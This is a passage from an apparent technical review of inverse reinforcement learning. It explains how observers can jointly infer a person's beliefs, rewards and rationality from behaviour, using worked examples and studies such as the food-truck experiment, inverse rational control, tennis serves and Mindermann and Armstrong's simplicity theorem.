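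Ana thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, and she would lose 1 point by getting wet. Ben thinks the chance is 0.3, but he would lose 3 points. Going out without an umbrella therefore has an expected loss of 0.9 points for each of them. If carrying an umbrella loses them 0.5 points and both follow softmax choice with $\alpha=1$, each takes the umbrella about 60% of the time.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
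| Believed chance of rain | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cost of getting wet | 1 | 3 |
| Takes the umbrella | 60% | 60% |
| Takes it after a forecast of 0.5, fully believed | 50% | 73% |
| Takes it after the same forecast, half believed | 55% | 67% |

From the 60% alone, the observer learns only the product of the belief and the penalty for getting wet. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty must be at least 0.9 points, but it has no upper limit. Potential shaping is a separate source of ambiguity about the rewards, and it remains even when the observer knows the beliefs.

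If both see a forecast of 0.5 and believe it, their choices begin to differ. The observer can use the new choice frequencies to work out how much each dislikes getting wet, and then what each believed before the forecast.

To do this, the observer has to know how far the forecast changed their minds. Suppose each of them settles halfway between the forecast and their earlier belief. An observer who assumes they fully adopt the forecast concludes that Ben loses 2.4 points instead of 3 when he gets wet, and that he originally put the chance of rain at 0.38 instead of 0.3. For Ana, the observer infers a loss of 1.4 points and an original probability of 0.64. Another forecast with a different probability would show how much weight they give to forecasts, provided that weight stays the same.

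Background knowledge can also help. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student who walks to the campus library and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on Saturday than at noon on Tuesday. If he is holding a book due tomorrow, he may have come to use the night drop box. This knowledge enters the calculation as a prior over combinations of beliefs and desires.

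In larger problems, beliefs can add far more unknowns than rewards do. Following Rawat and Rust's count, a bus manager's beliefs about how mileage changes could involve 90 × 90 × 2 = 16,200 transition probabilities, while his behaviour gives only 90 independent choice probabilities. To infer such beliefs, an observer has to restrict the form they can take.

### Passing one truck to look for another

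Baker and colleagues tested whether people make such joint inferences, using animations of a hungry student on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from the start, but a building hides the other spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one.

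The student evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese. The walk also suggests that they like Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appears. They must have hoped to find something better than the Korean truck, and they rejected the Lebanese one.

How much better depends on what the student believed. Suppose the hidden spot is five steps past the Korean truck, each step costs one point, and the student thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability $q$. For a perfect planner who does not care for Lebanese food, it is worth going to look if

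$$V_{\text{Mexican}}-V_{\text{Korean}}>\frac{10}{q}-5,$$

where each $V$ is the value of a meal. At $q=0.9$, Mexican food needs to be only about 6 points better. At $q=0.5$ it has to be 15 points better, and at $q=0.1$ it has to be 95 points better. A mild preference with a confident belief therefore explains the same walk as a strong preference with a faint hope.

Baker and colleagues' model treats the student as an agent in a POMDP. The student starts with some belief about the hidden spot, updates it by Bayes' rule based on what is in view, and chooses steps by the softmax formula. The program tries seven possible rewards for each truck, from −20 to 100, together with a grid of possible initial beliefs. For each combination, it computes the probability of the observed path.

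They compared this model with two simpler ones. One assumes that the student always knows where every truck is, which makes the trip behind the building look like a mistake. The other gives the student an initial belief that never changes, so it cannot explain why the student turns back after seeing the Lebanese truck.

Sixteen participants watched 78 scenes with different buildings, starting points and routes. They used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and what the student had thought, before setting out, was in the hidden spot. The full model matched these ratings substantially better than either simpler model. But many participants told the researchers afterwards that they had found the scenes that stopped halfway confusing.

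Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues later extended the approach to also infer what the moving person perceives (*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, 2017). Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended it to explain how people interpret statements about what someone else thinks or knows, using joint inference of goals, beliefs and plans (*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, 2024).

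### Ignorance, temptation or chance

The food-truck model allows for ignorance but assumes that the student plans consistently. Evans and colleagues drop that assumption in their model of the walker who passes the closed noodle shop. Their walker has a belief about which places are open, a liking for each place, a noise level $\alpha$, and a rate of hyperbolic discounting. The walker can also be consistent, naïve or sophisticated, as in the gym example. The program computes the probability of the walk for every combination of these properties on a grid.

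These conclusions are linked. If the walker firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, he probably likes noodles a lot. If he took the long way to avoid the doughnut shop, his liking for the vegetarian café must fall within a range that depends on his discounting. If he liked the café much more, he could have walked past the doughnuts without giving in, and if he liked it much less, he would have gone straight to them.

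An observer could distinguish these explanations by telling the walker that the noodle shop is closed. If he had been going the long way round for noodles, he should now take a different route, but if he was avoiding doughnuts, he should still go the long way.

A model that allows for temptation sometimes reverses the apparent preference. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two walks and at the vegetarian café on a third. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because a naïve person who sets out for the café may give in when passing the doughnut shop. This probability rises if the observer considers high noise less likely from the start. A model with consistent discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise.

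Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain walks in which the walker knew all the facts. The participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. One group then saw someone head for the café but stop at a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop was closer to the starting point. The other group saw someone take a longer route that avoided the doughnuts. On a three-point scale, the groups rated explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it higher than any others, such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

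### A wrong idea of the controls

Harold and the noodle lover are wrong about the state of the world. A person can also see the state perfectly but be wrong about what their actions do. Suppose someone steers a remote-controlled boat along a straight canal and wants it to stop at the 6-metre mark. They think a push of strength 1 moves the boat 1 metre, but it moves the boat 2 metres.

From the 0-metre mark, they give a push of 6, and the boat goes to 12. They then give a push of 6 the other way, and it returns to 0. Unless they learn from this, the boat will go back and forth forever. An observer who assumes that they understand the controls would conclude that they want the boat at 12 when it is at 0, and at 0 when it is at 12.

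The observer could instead assume that there is one target $g$ and that the person expects a push of strength 1 to move the boat $k$ metres. The two pushes then give $6k=g$ and $-6k=g-12$, whose only solution is $k=1$ and $g=6$. A helper that knows this can halve every push so that the boat goes where the person intended.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) apply this idea in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* by inferring a user's mistaken model of the controls and correcting for it. The quality of the correction depends on the accuracy of the inferred model. If the person actually wanted the boat to go back and forth, a helper that halved their pushes would prevent that.

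### A forager's changing beliefs

In Reddy and colleagues' setting, the state of the world is visible. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, consider an animal that can't see the state and is also wrong about how it changes. They assume the animal acts rationally given its own model of the world, and infer both that model and the animal's rewards.

The task has two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and each box shows one of five colours as an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can walk between the boxes, wait in the middle, or press a button to open the box where it is standing. It gains 1 point for food, loses 0.3 for each press, and loses 0.4 for moving from one box to the other. Waiting in the middle earns 0.2, because the animal can groom itself there.

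Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal, so they knew its beliefs and could check the results. The table shows the chance per time step that food appears in an empty box or disappears from a full one.

| | Box 1, appears | Box 1, disappears | Box 2, appears | Box 2, disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| According to the animal | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

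After the animal opens box 1, it knows that the box is now empty. Its mistake then makes it too hopeful about new food at first and slightly too pessimistic later. If it ignored the colours, it would put the chance of new food after three steps at 44%, when the correct figure is 37%. After ten steps, it would put the chance at 65%, when the correct figure is 67%.

The observer sees the colours, the animal's location, its actions and whether it gets food, but not its beliefs or its costs. The method again uses expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating the probability of each belief at each moment and adjusting the assumed rates and costs to fit the animal's actions. It produces a probability distribution over the animal's beliefs, which are themselves probabilities.

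After 5,000 time steps, the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. The estimates of the animal's model were close but not exact. They overstated the animal's optimism about food and offset this with too high a penalty for pressing the button, the same trade-off as with the umbrellas. When Wu and colleagues simulated another animal with the estimated values, it chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place and waited about as long between presses.

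They expect the errors to shrink with more data. That is plausible, because the trade-off between the cost of pressing the button and the rate at which food appears is not exact. A higher cost makes every press less attractive by the same amount, whereas a higher rate changes the animal's belief by an amount that depends on how long ago it last opened the box. It also helps that the observer knows the structure of the task. The observer allows for the animal being wrong about the numbers, but assumes it knows there are two boxes where food comes and goes.

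A grid of possible beliefs becomes too large when the hidden state is a position or a speed. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, studied a task in which an animal in virtual reality sees a "firefly" flash and has to stop close to where the flash appeared. In a simple version, the animal gets no further information after the flash, so it has to keep track of its own movement. If it overestimates the length of each stride by 25%, it will stop after 8 metres when the firefly was 10 metres from its starting point.

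Daptardar and colleagues first train a program to act well under every internal model in a chosen family, then search for the model that makes the observed actions most probable. In tests on simulated animals, the method recovered the true models as accurately as the amount of data allowed. They point out that inferring rewards and dynamics together is generally ill-posed and becomes solvable only if the possible models are limited enough. They also warn that a good fit to a real animal's behaviour would not prove that the animal's true model belongs to the family.

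### Known rewards and accurate beliefs

One way to identify beliefs is to study people whose reward is already known. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where it is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Suppose a player serves left and right equally often, although she wins more points when she serves left. If she cares only about winning, she must think the two directions are equally good.

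In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) analysed the directions of professional players' serves (left, right or at the receiver's body). A server who mixes directions to stay unpredictable should win equally often with each, since otherwise the server could win more by using the better ones more often. For most of the elite players, they rejected the hypothesis that win rates were equal across directions. They calculated that choosing the best direction for every serve would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's chance when serving to Nadal from 83% to 93.7%.

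These calculations assume that the receiver does not adapt, and Anderson and colleagues don't advise players to use such a predictable strategy. But they also found significant gains from mixed strategies that are harder to detect.

To find out why the players choose badly, Anderson and colleagues fitted models in which the server tries to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. The current-point model usually fitted best, and the players' choices were nearly optimal given the beliefs inferred with it. The researchers therefore attribute the losses mainly to wrong beliefs about the server's and receiver's strengths and weaknesses, not to an inability to optimise.

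That conclusion still depends on how far ahead the server looks. When Anderson and colleagues assumed that the server plans for the whole game, the beliefs they inferred were too pessimistic compared with the actual results, and they nearly always rejected the model. Identifying beliefs therefore requires a behavioural model even when the rewards are known. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. Their model has 324 combinations of score and recent serve directions, and a separate estimate for every serve and outcome would have required 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so they used 44 instead.

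Economists more often assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, which leaves only the rewards to infer. This assumption is called rational expectations. The observer can estimate the transition probabilities from data and treat them as the demonstrator's beliefs, as Rust did with the odometer readings.

If it really rains on 90% of days, an observer who assumes rational expectations is right about Ana but wrong about Ben. The observer concludes that Ben loses 1 point by getting wet, when he actually loses 3. The observer therefore predicts that Ben will take the umbrella 50% of the time after a forecast of 0.5, but he will take it 73% of the time. The observer can't detect this error from Ben's behaviour before the forecast.

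Rational expectations seems most plausible for people who do the same thing often, get quick feedback and have a lot to gain from being right. Professional tennis players meet all three conditions, so Anderson and colleagues' findings are a reason not to assume it by default. The findings don't measure how wrong a maintenance manager or a commuter would be.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

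Beliefs can also change because the demonstrator learns how the world works. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studies this in doctors who allocate livers for transplants. Medical knowledge about which patients benefit from which organs has changed over the decades, and the researchers want to trace how allocation decisions changed with it.

A demonstrator can have beliefs about the current state and beliefs about the environment. The forager's belief that there is food in box 1 is about the state, and an observer who knows the animal's model and sees the same colours can recalculate it. A doctor's belief about how much a patient's age matters is about the environment. It changes with how the doctor judges the results of earlier transplants, and the observer's data do not contain these judgements.

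Suppose a doctor estimates the weight of some patient feature as 0, with a variance of 1, and then gives an organ to a patient who has one unit of this feature. If the noise in outcomes also has a variance of 1, Bayes' rule moves the estimate to 1 if the doctor judges the outcome as 2, and to −0.5 if the doctor judges it as −1. The observer sees only who received the organ, and has to infer from later decisions which way the estimate moved.

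Hüyük and colleagues propose two algorithms for this. One assumes the doctor updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, while the other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly over time. Policymakers could use the result to check whether a new guideline had the intended effect. For example, a guideline might tell doctors to consider two features, but the inferred weights might show that only one became more important.

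The changing weights are harder to interpret as beliefs. The model assumes that the doctors are trying to learn one true set of weights. But the same decisions could result if doctors came to care more about long-term survival and less about the first year after the operation. To tell learning from a change in priorities, the observer would need other evidence, such as what doctors say about the likely outcomes of a transplant.

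### Concepts that do not match

In all these models, the observer and the demonstrator describe the world in the same terms. Ben may be wrong about the chance of rain, but he and the observer agree on what rain is. The problem is harder when the demonstrator thinks in concepts that have no counterpart in the observer's model.

Suppose someone always pays more for vanilla from the pod because it is natural. The observer's model describes foods by their molecules and how they are made. Pod vanilla and synthetic vanilla differ in price, minor ingredients and origin, and in the shops these differences always go together. The person's purchases therefore don't reveal what they would think of vanilla made by yeast in a steel tank. A forecast could correct Ben's belief, but telling this person a probability wouldn't settle the question.

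Such a description of the world is called an ontology. It consists of the possible states, the probability of starting in each one, and rules for how the states change and what one observes in them. The observer must then jointly infer the person's ontology, their values expressed in its terms, and the behavioural model.

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming that the person values states of the observer's own model, but people act on their own concepts. If someone gets a calculation wrong because they have never heard of quantum physics, an observer who makes this assumption has to conclude that they wanted the wrong answer or made an error. To predict such errors in new situations, the behavioural model would have to include the person's concepts.

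Suppose a program has somehow inferred all three unknowns and wants to help. It could imitate the person, which adds little. It could also search for plans that look good according to the person's own ontology. This makes use of the program's ability to search through many plans, but not of anything it knows about the world that the person doesn't. To use that knowledge, it has to translate the person's values into its own ontology. If $h$ is a course of events in the program's terms and $h'$ is one in the person's terms, the translated value is

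$$U_{\text{program}}(h)=\sum_{h'}\phi(h'\mid h)\,U_{\text{person}}(h'),$$

where $\phi(h'\mid h)$ is the probability that $h'$ is the right description of $h$ in the person's terms.

There are several reasons to doubt this would work. Without a good theory of how people think, the program's prior may give the person's true ontology little or no probability, and then the program won't find it however much data it gets. Many combinations of ontology, values and behavioural model also fit the same behaviour. The translation must also handle abstract concepts such as autonomy, which matter greatly to people but may not correspond to anything useful for predicting events.

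The translation also has to be right almost everywhere, because the program searches for the plan with the highest translated value. If the translation wrongly rates one plan in a million as wonderful, someone who checks a thousand random plans will probably find no errors, but a search through ten million plans will come across about ten. If the translation rates those plans above every good plan, the program will choose one of them.

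A person who checks the plan in advance, using their own ontology to predict its effects, will miss the effects of any technology they don't understand. If the program predicts the effects instead and translates them back into the person's terms, the check depends on the same translation that may be faulty.

Researchers disagree about whether to begin with the translation problem. Even when the observer and the person share all their concepts, nobody knows how to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. A method that could do this would also have to handle mistakes caused by wrong concepts, so it might solve the translation problem too. But a good translation method would not explain people's mistakes. The problem of finding a person's true goal from their behaviour may not have a well-defined answer, which would be a reason to avoid any design that depends on solving it.

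Such a design could rely on predictions of what people would do or approve of. In the vanilla example, the program would predict whether the person would buy the yeast product after reading how it is made, without having to represent "natural". But this works well only if people can understand the consequences of what they are judging.

Research on translation could still be useful for simpler goals. For instance, a program designed to produce diamonds should be able to recognise a diamond after it learns a new theory of physics. That requires linking its old concept of a diamond to a description in the new theory, but it doesn't require a theory of how people make mistakes.

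## A demonstrator whose rationality is unknown

The observers in the previous section did not know what the demonstrator believed, but they knew how the demonstrator turned beliefs and rewards into actions, apart from a few parameters such as a discount rate. If an observer cannot specify this behavioural model in advance, the model is another latent variable.

### Five accounts of one lunch routine

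Suppose a canteen offers salad and cake every day. Carl eats cake when it is on display, but salad when the cake is only listed on the menu. A friend would probably say that Carl wants salad but can't resist a cake he can see.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The observer in their model already knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so further observation would give no new information.

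The friend's account of Carl is one pair that fits, and the table adds four others.

| Account | Reward | Planner | What a helper maximising this reward would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | Salad 1, cake 0 | Takes the food on display, or the better food if nothing is on display | Salad every day |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever Carl does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cake on display days, salad on other days |
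| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows Carl's routine whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy, reversed | −1 for whatever Carl does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Salad on display days, cake on other days |
| The friend's, reversed | Salad −1, cake 0 | Takes the food on display, or the worse food if nothing is on display | Cake every day |

The three middle rows work for any policy. Let $R_\pi(s,a)$ be 1 if $a=\pi(s)$ and 0 otherwise, let $p_g$ be the greedy planner, and let $p_\pi$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. The reverse of a planner treats each reward function as its negative, so $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. The three pairs are then

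$$(p_g,R_\pi),\qquad (p_\pi,0),\qquad (-p_g,-R_\pi).$$

The last pair fits because its two minus signs cancel. Mindermann and Armstrong call these pairs degenerate. Each restates the policy and adds no information about what Carl wants.

The indifferent planner fits the behaviour equally well with any reward function, not just zero, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. This ambiguity is worse than that from potential shaping, which leaves the best policy in the same environment unchanged. Observations in new environments helped with Amin and Singh's optimal agent, but they don't necessarily help here, because the observer doesn't know how the planner will behave in those environments.

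A helper can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Let $D$ be the largest loss that any policy can suffer under any reward function, compared with the best policy for that function, and let $R$ be a reward function where this loss occurs. The best and worst policies for $R$ therefore differ in value by $D$. The helper's policy lies between them, so its losses under $R$ and $-R$ add up to $D$. Both reward functions fit what the person does, and the helper loses at least half of $D$ under at least one of them.

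### The shortest program

The greedy account of Carl looks contrived, so Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, might seem to rule it out. A common measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ in a given programming language. A million zeros have a short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior gives $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K(x)}$, so each extra bit of description length halves the probability.

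Mindermann and Armstrong's simplicity theorem has a short proof. If a pair fits, a program can produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes one short extra instruction, of $a$ bits, so

$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+a.$$

A program that produces the policy can in turn produce a degenerate pair with a few more lines. For the indifferent pair, these lines amount to "return this policy whatever the reward is, and set the reward to zero". If they take $b$ bits, then

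$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+b\le K(p,R)+a+b.$$

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest one. The greedy pair needs a line that compares an action with the policy and a loop that finds the highest reward. Its reverse adds two minus signs to these. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the additions take 100 bits each, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

The same trick with two minus signs works on the friend's account, which is the pair we are looking for. Reversing both parts adds only a few bits to its length, so simplicity barely distinguishes a Carl who wants salad from a Carl who wants cake but plans as if to avoid it. Which version is shorter may depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to maximise or to minimise.

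Being "nearly as simple" is not enough, however, for the simplicity prior to favour the degenerate pairs. A difference of 200 bits is tiny compared with a million, but it changes the prior odds by a factor of $2^{200}$. If the intended pair were the simplest by that margin, the prior would strongly favour it over all three. To conclude that Occam's razor favours the degenerate pairs, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the intended pair's complexity to be well above the minimum. They argue for this but present it as a conjecture.

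They argue that a realistic account of human error contains a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number. A full planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular account includes choices that the policy does not determine. Thinkers have long looked for a simple rule for separating wants from errors without finding one.

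These arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but they would need to show that it is more complex than the policy, which is complex too. If Carl's brain ran a planner on a reward function, the shortest program for his behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program. Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics. The best answer to this objection is that brains probably don't run a planner on a reward function. If behaviour comes from many interacting processes, the shortest program for it may not divide into a planner and a reward function, and nothing would then favour the intended division.

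### What the theorem leaves open

Description length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of bits. Description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. The theorem therefore applies to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations used in the proof have short descriptions. This excludes the language above, but there is no accepted general definition of "reasonable".

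Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Adding running time to the measure would penalise the greedy pair, which has to run Carl's whole policy once for each possible action to find the best one. But an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that it would not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. However, it would still allow a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest, since such a pair can divide the complexity between its two parts in any proportion.

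The theorem also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Another appendix describes Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens would beat. She might call because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and his confident play makes her expect to lose. Her call is rational under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

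An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might tell these cases apart. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above one half. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below one half. But the observer would have to know which process in her brain represents her chance of winning, and brain processes aren't labelled with what they represent.

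### Unlimited data and unlimited computing power

Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even though it is "easy" in the sense that every practical obstacle has been removed.

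A program can use the table directly if it only has to match an expert, but if it is supposed to do better, it must decide which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard as errors. Judging models by their accuracy, as is usual in machine learning, doesn't help with this decision, because a perfectly accurate model of the person's behaviour reproduces the errors too.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who begins a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. The dates alone fit a student who wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, which is the explanation most people would give. They also fit a student who wanted to finish even later and overestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student followed the best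 plan apart from random noise cannot reach either explanation.

Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that fully describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as fully describing their behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might produce a full description of those departures, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

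### Assumptions about what counts as an error

People nevertheless often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They propose building a small set of these assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, into the observer.

One candidate is that people are right when they express regret. Suppose Carl says after eating cake that he wishes he had taken the salad. If he is right, salad was the better choice that day, which excludes the greedy pair, the indifferent pair and the reverse of the friend's pair. The reversed greedy pair still fits, because it assigns −1 to whatever Carl does. But if Carl says on other days that he is glad he took the salad, that pair is excluded too, and only the friend's remains of the five accounts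 in the table.

Carl's words are not enough without this assumption, because speaking is also an action, and a planner with a reward for saying such things would fit his remarks perfectly. Remarks can also mislead in ordinary ways. Someone who opens a present in front of the aunt who chose it may sound delighted whatever it is, and if a person regrets every decision, we learn little from their regret about this one. An observer who tries to list all the exceptions again has to separate wants from errors, this time in what people say.

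Under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah discusses a similar proposal, in which a program would trust what people say about how they want their lives to go. He treats this as a model of mistakes in which any action except these statements may be an error. He thinks it is better than most such models but could still be wrong. For example, people may say that they want no outside influence on their values when some influence would have been better for them.

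*Normative assumptions*, an essay by Armstrong, looks for the principle behind such judgements. He compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers hear a random number before they make an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them, and he expects them to offer more after a compliment. In the third, they also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the whole world. The change in price could be the same each time, but Armstrong would call it a bias in the first version, rational in the third and something in between in the second. On this view, judging whether someone is rational depends largely on a theory of what should not matter to them.

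Such a theory needs psychology as well as logic. A person whose preferences run in a circle may pay repeatedly to swap one item for another. The payments would make sense for someone who enjoyed swapping, but we take them for a mistake because people rarely care about such things. Armstrong suggests training a program to recognise the main human emotions, and the stories people tell about themselves, before it interprets their answers. He concedes that this training would again depend on human labels, and that different cultures would resolve the remaining conflicts differently.

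The assumption about rationality also determines what counts as manipulation. Someone might buy a product they had never wanted after seeing an aggressive advertisement. They may still be rational and now want the product, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden their judgement. An appendix to Mindermann and Armstrong's paper shows that both explanations fit the behaviour. A helper that adopts the first will regard the advertisement as harmless. Adopting the second is also risky, because a helper that considers people irrational can increase their inferred reward by taking decisions away from them.

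### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the planner with much weaker assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the observer knows the reward function in some of the tasks or the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known for some tasks, the program adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's on those tasks. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the remaining tasks until the policies match there too. If no rewards are known, the program first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The optimal agent is only a starting point, so the final planner can differ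 from it.

Shah and colleagues simulated six demonstrators, five biased and one optimal, in random 14 × 14 grids where seven cells carried a reward or penalty. Two of the biased agents discounted hyperbolically, one naïve and the other sophisticated, as in the gym example. A myopic agent saw only nearby rewards, while an overconfident and an underconfident one misjudged how often their moves would fail. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the softmax formula. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. With known rewards, 7,000 of them were used to train the planner.

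The table shows the reward a perfect planner would obtain with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns are averages of the results for individual agents.

| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assuming softmax choice | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
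| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network and rewards learned together, from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| The same without the optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assuming a near-optimal agent | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, both ways of learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but much of the gain came from not having to know whether the agent was noisy. An observer who knew only whether the agent was noisy, and assumed softmax choice or optimality accordingly, would have averaged 85.7%. Learning the planner without known rewards averaged less than a point more than this, and learning it with known rewards about four points more. The benefit was clearest for noisy agents with hyperbolic discounting, where learning with known rewards raised the result from about 76% under the softmax assumption to almost 99%.

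Using a neural network as the planner also reduced performance when the agent was optimal. An exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, and they recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases. The table supports this for agents without noise, but for noisy agents the exact planner did badly because it assumed too little noise.

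The version without the optimal start is the closest to learning from behaviour alone. Its inferred rewards were nearly worthless, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 70% of the noiseless agents' actions, compared with 62% for the version that started from an optimal agent. It had found planners and rewards that together predicted the actions well, although the rewards were not the agents' own. This is the problem that Christiano and the simplicity theorem describe, in an experiment where the true rewards were known.

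All of these demonstrators were simulated, and each had the same bias in every task. A real person may plan a commute well and a pension badly. Known rewards are also rare outside games and sports.

### Planners that leave traces

A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its move. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it prefers.

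Behaviour can also be evidence against a model of how a demonstrator plans, provided that the observer restricts the possible rewards in advance. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with limited attention who has to avoid cones and parked cars, then fits a model of a driver who notices everything. Even with some adjustable extra rewards, an adjustable discount rate and two kinds of random error, this model cannot reproduce the behaviour. This test, like Rust's test of a short-sighted model of Zurcher, works only because the rewards are restricted.

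Another response is to accept that several models fit the behaviour and work out what they jointly imply. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this for an agent's model of the world, which includes how it assigns rewards. It looks for the set of actions the agent might take in a new situation, given what its past behaviour leaves uncertain.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, weaken the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. Their demonstrator may start out badly and need only improve, like someone who tries many kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers. The total reward the demonstrator misses in $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, where $f(T)/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The observer sees the choices but not how much the demonstrator enjoyed them.

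The observer can find the best option in the long run by always guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one. Each guess is as good as the choice it copies, so the total loss from the guesses is at most $1+f(T)$, where the 1 allows for the first guess. If $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, the average loss after 10,000 films is about 0.01 per film, on a scale where the best and worst films differ by 1.

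But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no method can reliably recover how much better the best option is than the others, just as error-free comparisons did not show the size of a preference. The observer can recover this difference if the person follows the softmax formula and gradually learns the true rewards, but the observer must know the noise level $\alpha$ and the sum of all the rewards in advance.

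## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

An observer who cannot infer how a person plans has to assume a model of their planning, and any model simple enough to use will be partly false. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found observable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard behavioural models. How much such errors matter depends on how far they move the inferred reward from the true one.

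### Iced tea and the weather

Machine learning methods usually pick the model settings that best predict the data. Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that this is a poor way to infer latent variables when the model is misspecified. Nobody observes these variables, so their inferred values can shift to make up for whatever the model leaves out.

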